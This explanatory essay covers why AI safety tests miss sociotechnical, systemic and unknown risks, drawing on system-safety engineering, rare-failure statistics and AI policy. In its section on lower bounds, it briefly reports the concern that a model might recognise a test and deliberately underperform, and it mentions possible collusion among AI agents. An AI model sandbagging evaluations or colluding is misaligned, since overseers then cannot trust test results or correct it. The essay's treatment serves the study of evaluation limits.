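# Sociotechnical, systemic and unknown risks from AI, and why they are hard to test for

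## The three kinds of risk and how they differ

AI safety testing checks whether an AI system could harm people, ideally before many people use it. Much of the current work is on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text in reply to a user's message (the "prompt"). The most common kind of test gives a model a fixed list of prompts, grades its answers against a marking scheme and produces an overall mark. This can measure how often the model answers badly on those prompts.

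Testing largely misses three kinds of risk. A sociotechnical risk is a risk of harm that depends on how a system, its users and their setting affect each other. A systemic risk is a risk of harm to a whole society, economy or institution, arising from many systems and users together. An unknown risk is of a kind that nobody has identified yet, so nobody has written a test for it.

### How an ordinary safety test works

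An evaluation is any organised attempt to measure what an AI system does or what effects it has. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) separates exploratory evaluations, in which testers probe a system without a fixed plan, from directed ones, which follow set steps. In a directed evaluation, the tester first picks a target, such as bias. The tester then operationalises it, which means turning an abstract concern into something countable, such as how strongly a model links certain jobs with one gender. Finally, the tester takes the measurement and judges whether the result is good enough. That judgement depends on values, as does the choice of target, because someone has to decide which harms deserve a test.

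A benchmark is a reusable directed evaluation. It has a fixed set of inputs and a scoring rule, so anyone can run it on several models to compare them. In safety work the score is usually a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

A rate of this kind depends on the list of prompts as much as on the model. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, illustrate the point with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. On one benchmark it refused 81% of the prompts about sexual content and 85% of those about violence or extremism, which looks like much the same performance. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, however, sexual content made up 5.9% of use and violence or extremism 0.8%. Yu and colleagues multiply the two quantities:

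calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real use

This gives about 1.2 unrefused requests per hundred for sexual content and 0.12 per hundred for violence or extremism, a tenfold difference that the refusal rates don't show. The estimate is rough because the collected conversations are not a representative sample of all use.

A much more elaborate test in the same paper measures how well chatbots answer American teenagers with mental-health problems. The prompts include open disclosures, hints, role-play and conversations that reveal the problem gradually. A language model marks each answer on a scale designed for rating therapists who treat young people. Yu and colleagues weight the marks by how common and how severe each problem is, and by estimates of how many teenagers use each product. They estimate that ChatGPT shows too little empathy or understanding in 4.2% of teenagers'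 conversations about non-suicidal self-injury, or roughly 100,000 exchanges a month.

That number is far more informative than a pass rate alone, but they stress that it is an estimate of exposure, not a count of teenagers harmed. On 30 sampled answers, the automatic marker matched a human expert 77% of the time, and most disagreements arose where the expert saw an implied meaning beyond the literal words. The test also does not measure what a teenager did after reading the reply.

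### One health chatbot, three risks

Suppose the developer of a chatbot that answers health questions writes 500 descriptions of illnesses, each with every relevant symptom, and asks doctors to mark the chatbot's replies. The doctors find sound advice in 98% of them. (These figures are invented.) Even if that result is accurate, things can still go wrong in at least three ways.

A man with chest discomfort asks the chatbot about heartburn but does not mention the ache in his left arm, which he blames on gardening. The chatbot suggests an antacid, as a doctor who read only the typed message might have done. The harm arises from their interaction, because the man did not know the ache was relevant and the chatbot did not ask about other symptoms. The setting also matters, because a nurse might have caught the omission if he had typed the same message in a clinic's waiting room.

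This is a sociotechnical risk. It becomes visible during use, sometimes within hours. The man himself, the doctor who treats him later, or a researcher who watches real people consult the system could observe it. The company that runs the chatbot has a record of the conversation, but the missing symptom isn't in it. Other harms of this kind build up more slowly. Weidinger and colleagues mention the hypothesis that overuse of technology deepens feelings of isolation. This may show only after frequent use and in the hours between sessions, so researchers would have to follow people over time to see it.

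Suppose 1,000 clinics use chatbots to sort incoming patients, and each chatbot has a 1% chance of misreading the early signs of a new infection. If every clinic uses a different chatbot and their errors are unrelated, about ten clinics will get it wrong, and a patient who seeks a second opinion elsewhere will probably get the right answer. If all the clinics use the same chatbot, there is a 99% chance that none of them makes the mistake and a 1% chance that they all make it at once. The average number of mistaken clinics is ten in both cases, so a benchmark would show the same error rate, even though a whole country can miss the outbreak only when the clinics share a chatbot.

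The shared mistake is a systemic risk because it arises from many clinics adopting the same model, and it becomes visible only after that happens. A single patient or clinic would see one misdiagnosis. Recognizing the mistake as shared takes data from many clinics, which a health ministry, an insurer or an epidemiologist might have.

Nobody can give a real example of an unknown risk, because describing the risk makes it known, but a hypothetical case told in hindsight comes close. Suppose that, some years on, doctors notice that patients who consulted the chatbot before seeing them now describe their symptoms in its phrases, and that the odd personal wording that used to point to one particular illness has disappeared. If nobody had thought of this beforehand, nobody could have written a prompt to reveal it. This kind of harm is noticed only after it has begun, if at all, and probably by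 chance, because nobody has the job of looking for it.

### The three layers of evaluation and their origin in engineering

The idea that harm can arise from interactions between parts, rather than from a single part, is older than modern AI. Weidinger and colleagues take it from system safety, a branch of safety engineering they associate above all with the engineer Nancy Leveson. Earlier methods developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained processes. Engineers divided a plant into components, worked out how each could fail, and treated the sum of those assessments as an assessment of the whole. This approach suits a row of valves, but it works much less well for people and software, because they can interact in many different ways and an accident can follow even when every component works as designed.

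A case from shipping shows what a component-by-component assessment can leave out. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, consider the refuelling of ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether escaping hydrogen will exceed its flammability limit in 200 seconds, which gives the operators in the control room time to act. The traditional expression for risk is a set of triplets:

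R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Here sᵢ is an accident scenario, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its consequences. If engineers add a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data, fewer leaks go unpredicted and the calculated risk typically falls. But the expression has no term for whether the operators understand the new equipment, or whether a reliable system has made them complacent.

In the standards and literature they reviewed, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin found no factor for how well the technology, the operators and the organisation fit together. They propose one that ranges from 0 to 2, with values above 1 raising the risk. Estimating it means judging things like training, trust and safety culture, so for now it is mostly a placeholder for a missing measurement.

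Weidinger and colleagues apply the same thinking to generative AI by dividing evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the system's surroundings than the last.

- **Capability.** Testers examine the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. For misinformation, they measure how often a model produces false statements.
- **Human interaction.** Testers study people using the system. Whether anyone believes a false statement depends on who reads it, in what kind of application, and whether a label marks it as machine-made.
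- **Systemic impact.** Researchers study the society, economy or natural environment around the system. Whether false statements damage trust in shared media depends partly on social norms and on institutions that check facts.

The health chatbot's 500-question exam belongs to the capability layer, the man with the aching arm to human interaction, and the 1,000 clinics to systemic impact. Different organisations also tend to be responsible for testing each layer. Weidinger and colleagues give developers the main responsibility for capability. They think companies that build applications are best placed to study human interaction, including how well a system works in different fields and for different groups of users. Governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to assess systemic impact, because they have expertise in particular fields and can track effects over long periods.

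The layers overlap. Red teaming, a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries, normally tests capability, but it also provides some evidence about human interaction if researchers record how hard the adversary had to work. Researchers also don't have to study the layers in order. For example, an economist can forecast effects on employment while engineers are still training the model.

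The term "sociotechnical" can be confusing because Weidinger and colleagues apply it to their whole framework, including the systemic layer. Sociotechnical risk in the narrower sense, as in the example of the man and his heartburn, matches only the human interaction layer. Unknown risks have no layer of their own. Weidinger and colleagues discuss them under the limits of evaluation, noting that unanticipated failures are "by definition, not tested for".

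### Awareness and understanding

For unknown risks, writers on AI safety often borrow a scheme made famous by Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who in 2002 spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Lawfare's *The Fourth Quadrant* points out that he skipped the remaining combination, the unknown knowns. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, set out all four on two axes. Awareness is whether people have the risk in view. Understanding is whether they have knowledge of how it works. Yu and colleagues adapt this version to sort safety benchmarks, and they place the great majority among the known knowns. With the health chatbot as the example, the matrix looks like this:

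| | Aware of the risk | Not aware of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | *Known known:* the model sometimes gives a wrong dose for a common drug. Testers can count the errors. | *Unknown known:* machine-learning researchers know that accuracy falls when patients differ from those in the training data, but the chatbot's testers have not considered it. |
| **Not understood** | *Known unknown:* the developer expects further training on clinic records to change the model's behaviour, but cannot say how. | *Unknown unknown:* nobody can fill in this cell in advance. |

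Wisakanto and colleagues suggest measurement for known knowns and scenario modelling for known unknowns. For unknown knowns, they recommend monitoring systems in use, testing rigorously and reviewing assumptions critically. Unknown unknowns call for open-ended exploration of how a system might fail, repeated as the system changes.

Unknown knowns are risks that people are unaware of even though others understand them, or they themselves once did. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives forgotten or ignored knowledge as its example, and Lawfare adds facts that people wish were untrue. A team testing a chatbot may be able to uncover such risks simply by reading another field's journals.

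*Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (2023) defines an unknown unknown as a relevant future event that nobody can describe beforehand, so more reading doesn't help. This is a deeper difficulty than a shortage of data, because common definitions of risk assume that the harm can be described. The EU's AI Act, for instance, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and nobody can estimate either for a harm they can't describe. The white paper makes a similar point about the definition in international standards, which covers uncertainty about events that people can already name. The unknown unknowns cell is the only one in the matrix that contains unknown risks in the strict sense.

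The matrix and the layers sort risks by different properties. "Sociotechnical" and "systemic" describe where a harm arises, while "unknown" describes what people know at a given date, so the categories can overlap. For example, the harm from patients borrowing the chatbot's phrases was unknown before anyone noticed it. It was also sociotechnical, because it arose from what patients took from the chatbot into the consulting room, and it would be systemic as well if it weakened diagnosis across a whole health service.

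Once someone discovers an unknown risk, it is no longer unknown, but it can still be sociotechnical or systemic. Yu and colleagues cite work in which researchers had language models write large numbers of test questions, which revealed unexpected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Once the behaviour had been described, anyone could write a benchmark for it. The overlap between unknown risks and the other two kinds probably matters most at the scale of society. Wisakanto and colleagues think that technical properties of AI systems are the easiest to measure, while effects on society include some risks that people neither recognise nor understand.

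### Several meanings of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it has a fairly settled meaning. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces it through studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off further failures across the financial system. A much-cited definition refers to breakdowns in an entire system rather than in its parts. After the 2008 crisis, another scholar emphasized how one event can start a series of losses that spreads from institution to institution, a process called contagion.

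The 1,000 clinics fail in another way. No clinic's mistake causes a mistake at the clinic down the road. They all go wrong together because they share a model. Hacker and colleagues argue that AI and large online platforms create common points of failure which the traditional financial formulations do not fully capture. They list four levels at which systemic risk from AI can appear:

- one widely adopted model fails;
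- several models fail in step, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data;
- a model inside a large platform sets off feedback loops;
- a model becomes part of an institution such as the police or a court.

The clinic example is a risk at the level of a single widely adopted model. It could still lead to contagion, for example if patients the clinics had wrongly sent home then overwhelmed the hospitals.

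Scientific assessments of AI now commonly use "systemic risk" in a looser sense. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control over an AI system under malfunctions. Its systemic risks include effects on labour markets and human autonomy, which are broad effects on society that need not involve a chain of failures or a sudden collapse.

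EU law draws the line elsewhere. The definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives it, has three parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
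- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of businesses that build on a model.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, give examples of systemic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and problems of control. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes others from the same recital, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes.

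Tests of a single model can partly assess several of these risks. A tester can give a model some flawed software and count how often it finds a way to break in, or have specialists judge whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. These tests measure the model's capability, but the eventual harm also depends on attackers, defenders and access to materials. The Act relies on capability being measurable. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk. The legal category therefore includes many risks that ordinary safety tests can partly assess, so it is a poor guide to which risks are hard to test for.

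The legal category also leaves out some harms that are hard to test for. Hacker and colleagues object that models well behind the frontier can cause large-scale discrimination or error, and that the Act may overlook smaller systems embedded deeply in critical infrastructure. Their objection seems right, at least if the aim is to capture harm to whole institutions. If the 1,000 clinics shared a modest, specialised medical model, their simultaneous mistake would be systemic in the ordinary sense. But it would fall outside Article 3(65), because the risk would not be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

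## Theoretical reasons why these risks resist testing

Most of the difficulty in testing for sociotechnical, systemic and unknown risks comes from what a test of a model measures. It would remain even if a developer had the budget to write more prompts, hire better graders and repeat every test.

### Outputs, users and settings

A benchmark fixes the prompts and records the outputs. In the notation of probability, it estimates P(output | prompt), the chance that the model gives a particular reply to a particular message. Harm in real use depends on several other things:

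expected harm = Σ P(user, setting) × P(prompt | user, setting) × P(output | prompt) × harm(output, user, setting)

The sum covers every combination of user, setting, prompt and output. Only P(output | prompt) describes the model alone. The other terms describe who uses the model and where, what they type, and how much damage a given output does to that user in that setting. The problem in the case of the man with the aching arm was in these other terms.

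A model that scores better on a test can still cause more harm, because people adapt to the tools they use and may check a better model less carefully. Suppose an old chatbot gives bad advice in 5% of consultations and its wary users catch 80% of the mistakes, so they act on bad advice in 1% of consultations. A new version gives bad advice in only 2% of consultations, but its users trust it and catch just 20% of the mistakes, so they act on bad advice in 1.6% of consultations. If they had stayed as wary as before, that figure would have fallen to 0.4%. These numbers are invented, and whether people really relax this much is an empirical question that testing the model on more prompts can't answer.

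*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a highway. US investigators found that the car's vision system could not identify a truck crossing its path, which a test of that component could have revealed. They also found that the design let the driver ignore the road for long stretches. Testers could have discovered this second problem in advance only by watching people drive.

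In some cases the outputs contain no trace of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a phishing email is just a regular email. The malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model has no access to. A marketing department and a fraudster could send the model identical requests, and a test that examines only prompts and outputs could not distinguish between them.

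Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a test of outputs measures the harm fairly directly. They also think it makes sense to study models when the worry is that people will rely on flawed legal or medical advice. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, objects to blanket statements in either direction and argues that some safety measures belong at the model level. The two essays agree more than their titles suggest. A score predicts harm when the harm lies in the output itself, or when testers know how users will behave. Otherwise it measures only one term of the sum, and only if the benchmark has good construct validity, meaning that its score measures what it is meant to measure.

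### Safety as a property of whole systems

Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, makes a more general argument based on the difference between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench, but Leveson argues that statements about the "safety of the valve" are meaningless without information about the plant around it. Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system, just as an apple's shape belongs to the apple and not to its individual cells.

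The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how a system can fail when none of its parts fails. As engineers expected, the landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The onboard software, following its specification, treated these signals as evidence of landing and shut off the descent engines too early. The legs and the software each met their requirements, so both would have passed tests against those requirements.

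The interacting parts of a system can include people. On the day the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, it was working an unfamiliar route. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach one of the car decks at high spring tide, so crews filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to schedule, the first officer returned to the wheelhouse before the ship left its moorings, as officers commonly did, instead of staying to see the bow doors closed. The captain thought they were shut and sailed with them open. Each step had an ordinary reason, and testing the doors would not have revealed the pressure to keep to schedule.

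Engineers often study the parts of a system separately. According to Leveson, this works when the parts operate independently, without feedback loops, behave the same alone as together, and interact simply enough that each interaction can be considered separately. Much of physics meets these conditions. Other systems, like the molecules in a gas, are so disordered that averages describe them well. Complex software and social systems fall in between, too complex to take apart completely and too structured for averages to be trustworthy. The same is probably true of a chatbot and its users, since what people ask depends on what the chatbot told them last time.

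A good record in one system is therefore weak evidence about another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new subsystem in Boeing's 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

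Kroll and colleagues treat benchmark results for fairness, safety and alignment like tests of a valve. They consider good results necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. Leveson goes further, arguing that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A plant with unreliable valves can be safe if every valve fails into a harmless position, and a mediocre medical chatbot might be safe if a pharmacist checks every dose. On this view, a poor score does not prove that a system is dangerous. Leveson's position seems better supported, although in practice few people would want to rely only on the pharmacist's checks.

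The argument also applies to repairs. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that focusing on the broken levee neglected other causes of the nearly 1,400 deaths, including weakened public services. Similarly, developers could make their models better at refusing bad requests without much reducing the harm people suffer.

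If safety belongs to the whole system, and every system is part of a larger one, assessors must set a boundary to ever finish an assessment. Dobbe, following Leveson, recommends that designers draw it to include the accident-related conditions that they have some control over. For a driver-assistance feature, that would include how long the driver can look away but not the weather, though designers could still restrict use of the feature in fog. Where to draw the boundary remains a matter of judgement, and Leveson's theory includes no rule for how much a given benchmark score should count once the boundary is drawn.

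### One model at one moment

Measuring a systemic risk requires observing a population over time, such as how many hospitals make the same mistake in one week or how an occupation changes over ten years, but tests examine one model at one moment. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same distinction in finance. It treats a single AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) as a problem of model risk, and a fleet of agents built on one model as a problem of financial stability. The fleet's combined losses may exceed what a bank can tolerate even when every agent looks acceptable by itself.

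An obvious reply is that testers can multiply. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this with a simple formula:

expected failures = number of queries × failure rate

A model that fails once in 10,000 queries and handles ten million queries a day will fail about 1,000 times a day on average. That average holds even if the failures come in clusters, because averages add whether or not the events are connected. If total harm is proportional to the number of failures, a good test of one model and a count of its queries give a reasonable estimate of the average harm to a whole society.

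Harm is often not proportional to the number of failures. A health service that can absorb 1,000 misdirected patients over a year may not cope with 1,000 in one morning. Hacker and colleagues note that systemic harm sometimes exceeds the total of the individual harms because an institution stops working. Predicting this requires knowing whether failures will coincide, which, as in the example of the 1,000 clinics, can't be determined from each clinic's failure rate.

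A system in use can also change the conditions under which it was tested. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts crime. Engineers may adjust the model until its outputs pass a statistical test for bias. But police officers who use it still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily, and the arrest records become training data for the next version, which brings the bias back. Even a perfectly accurate test on the day of release could miss this bias, because the data that carry it do not exist yet.

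In principle, testers could run many models alongside simulated institutions over time, but the results would depend on the testers' assumptions about how banks, patients or police forces respond, as well as on the models.

There are strong arguments that tests cannot detect some systemic harms, but these arguments give no reason to think the harms are happening and do not show how large the risks are. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have raised concerns about AI agents colluding or failing together, but that empirical evidence remains limited.

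### Tests without a target

A test needs inputs that might bring out a failure and a description of the failure, so that a marker can recognise it. For an unknown risk, nobody has either. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI, stress that evaluators can investigate only the capabilities they think of. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that humans miss, and that experts therefore could not list in advance.

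This argument needs some qualification, because people do find things they were not looking for. Researchers discovered sycophancy, for example, through large numbers of machine-written questions. But somebody had to look at the results and notice a pattern. A fixed scoring rule gives full marks to any answer that is bad in a way its designers did not anticipate. Broad searches can therefore find some unknown risks, but what they find depends heavily on who reads the results.

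### Rare failures and the rule of three

It helps to look at a neighbouring problem that has exact answers. Suppose testers know precisely which failure they fear and would recognise it at once, but it happens very rarely. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5% and solve:

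(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model completes a number of independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by that number. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, or about 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be zero, but a model that fails 300 times in a million would still pass this test about one time in twenty. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. A failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures in every billion queries.

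Kaur calculates how often a flawed model would complete a test with no failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
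| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These results assume ideal conditions, which real tests don't meet. One assumption is that the trials are independent, but benchmark writers often produce whole families of prompts from one template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family tends to handle the rest. Kaur estimates that with families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, a set of prompts is worth only about 29% of its nominal size. As a rough guide, after a test with 10,000 such prompts, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1,000 per million uses, instead of 300.

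The test cases must also resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 among themselves and 0.057 against the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary users, and the benchmarks may be much closer to what attackers type, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. If a model fails only in a kind of conversation that the test never includes, passing the test puts no upper limit on how often the model fails in real use.

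Finally, a test can only count the failures that its marker recognises. If the marker notices one failure in ten, 10,000 clean trials are consistent with as many as 3,000 failures in a million uses. If the marker notices none, the trials put no limit on the number of failures. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalises this problem by describing an agent in terms of the inputs it can and cannot tell apart. An agent must respond in the same way to inputs that look the same to it, and this applies to evaluators as much as to the models they evaluate. The distinctions an evaluator can make therefore limit what an evaluation can certify. Adding a second evaluator to check the first may move the limit, but the second has blind spots too.

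Testers can do better than counting clean runs. Jones and colleagues sent models the same request many times, because a model that nearly always refuses a request may still give a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. They estimated the probability of a dangerous answer for each request in a small test set, took the ten highest values and extended the trend using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reported similar success in a test with 7,725 paraphrased harmful queries, using 30% of them to predict the risk from the rest.

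A determined adversary can also learn more from each attempt than from a prompt on a fixed list. Suppose a red-teaming method would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. By Kaur's calculation, a passive benchmark might need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence about a failure that happens once in a thousand prompts. If the method would also break 85% of acceptable models, failing to break a model raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To find out which case applies, testers have to try the method on a reference model known to have the flaw.

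These methods make rare failures of a known kind much easier to test for, but they do not work for unknown risks. Jones and colleagues must specify a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, before they can estimate its probability, and nobody can build a reference model with a flaw that no one has identified.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

There is an estimate that does not require anyone to name a failure beforehand. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to a 1953 paper by Good, who reported on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre of the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a kind nobody has seen yet is

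number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 chatbot sessions and sort the failures they find by kind, counting sessions without a failure as one very common kind. If twelve kinds turn up exactly once, the chance that the next session will bring a new kind of failure is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%.

Twelve of the 10,000 sessions are of a kind that appears in none of the other 9,999, so each would have surprised someone who had read all the rest. Provided that users and the model do not change, the chance that the next session will be of a new kind is therefore about 12 in 10,000.

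This estimate is less certain than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a mathematical worst-case bound on the error, which is about five percentage points either way for 10,000 cases at 95% confidence. The actual error is usually much smaller, but the bound alone does not rule out a true figure of 5%, about forty times the estimate.

The answer also depends on how finely the reviewers divide failures into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies Good–Turing reasoning to devices that recognise physical activities from motion sensors. Dividing the 14 activities in one dataset by sensor tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 observed states. With a still finer division, about 95% of expected use fell into states with fewer than five examples in the data. Similarly, a reviewer who labels every failure "bad medical advice" will find hardly any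 kinds that occur only once, while one who separates failures by drug, dose and patient may find hundreds.

Even a precise estimate would not measure severity. The 0.12% could be garbled punctuation or fatal advice, because the formula counts kinds of failure and weights them all equally. Pal and colleagues add a separate weight for the consequences of each state, but somebody has to supply those weights, and there is nothing to base them on for a failure that nobody has seen.

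Failures that reviewers cannot recognise are a worse problem. Reviewers class them as ordinary sessions, so they never count as a kind seen once. Careless reviewers, who spot fewer odd cases, will therefore tend to get a lower and more reassuring estimate. If patients gradually lost their own ways of describing an illness, the loss would not show up at all, because every session would look normal.

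### Lower bounds on capability

Barnett and Thiergart's main argument is that testing gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. If a model completes a task, such as finding a certain type of security flaw, it has that capability, at least under the conditions of the test. If it does not complete the task, the testers may simply have asked in the wrong way.

Their best example comes from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around a model that help it work through a task. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times, so treating 5% as its upper limit would have underestimated it by a factor of twenty.

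Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell when testers have found everything a model can do. Further training, new tools or examples in the prompt might each bring out abilities that the tests missed. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Testers can try to train this behaviour away for skills where they have examples of good performance, but not for skills beyond any human, because no examples exist. Barnett and Thiergart also don't think developers can count on milder abilities appearing early enough to serve as a warning.

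Barnett and Thiergart concede that to test for misuse by people, testers only need to get more out of a model than attackers would, not find everything it can do. Testers also have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle, but they doubt that current evaluations achieve it, and the advantage largely disappears if attackers obtain the model itself. For a misaligned system acting autonomously, testers need to know what it can do on its own initiative, which may be more than any of them managed to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart also say, with considerable uncertainty, that future systems may need less special scaffolding and so be easier to test.

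However, a benchmark result is a lower bound only for the tested task under the tested conditions. It is not a lower bound for how well a system would do an office job, and certainly not for the harm it does. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate capability as well as understate it, because they leave out much of the mess of real tasks. It recommends a few long, realistic trials in which people remove irrelevant obstacles, so that testers can see how far a system gets at its best.

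It would also be a mistake to treat a missing upper bound as evidence of a hidden danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that gaps in evaluation in general create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability exists. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that, because testing the model is the only tool its developer has before release, the developer should keep testing, publish the results as lower bounds and disclose how hard the testers tried.

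### Safety engineering with incomplete knowledge

In every field of safety, people act on incomplete knowledge. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the example of the Space Shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components in the most critical categories. At any given time, NASA had issued over 3,000 waivers that allowed flights to go ahead with potential problems not fully resolved. Two Shuttles were lost, so NASA's approach is not a good model. But Dulac and colleagues argue that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if engineers had to resolve every uncertainty before use.

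After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that some accidents are impossible to foresee or prevent when the parts of a system interact in complex ways and affect each other quickly. Dulac and colleagues accept that these features raise the risk, but they think his conclusion is too pessimistic. Engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario, but they can prevent whole classes of accident by removing a hazard, and they can limit the damage from causes they have not identified. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats even if no one has listed all the ways it might sink.

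Tests can also rule out particular failures. If 1% of replies are harmful, a test with 299 independent prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding none, and most of the test suites Kaur examined are larger than that. Kaur compares AI testing to medicine before and after thalidomide, the drug whose harms small early trials had missed. Trials remained in use after thalidomide, but they had to be large enough to support the claims that companies made from them.

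Truly unknown risks may cause fewer disasters than one might expect. Kroll and colleagues argue that before catastrophes such as Challenger and Bhopal, people knew about the hazards, but organisations failed to act because of social, political and economic pressures. Some engineers knew how the Challenger's rubber seals could fail, so a manager willing to listen would have helped more than a better test.

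This refutes the claim that testing is pointless, but it helps less with unknown risks than it may seem to. The lifeboat protects against unknown causes of a known harm, since everyone understands what it means for a ship to sink. If nobody has thought of the harm itself, nobody knows what protection to prepare. Dulac and colleagues also observe that the organisations with the most admired safety records, such as air traffic control, rely on stable technology that their staff understand almost completely. AI developers have neither stable technology nor that level of understanding.

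Air traffic control shows that a system can guard against mistakes without predicting them. Its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, so that there is time to correct one controller's mistake before it causes harm. Similarly, a health ministry could have its 1,000 clinics use several different chatbots, to guard against many of the mistakes they would all share if they used the same one.

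## What reviews of existing safety tests found

The limits of testing a model by itself matter more because, as of 2023, few safety evaluations covered users or institutions. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) summarised a Google DeepMind survey of safety evaluations of generative AI. Of these, 85.6% addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

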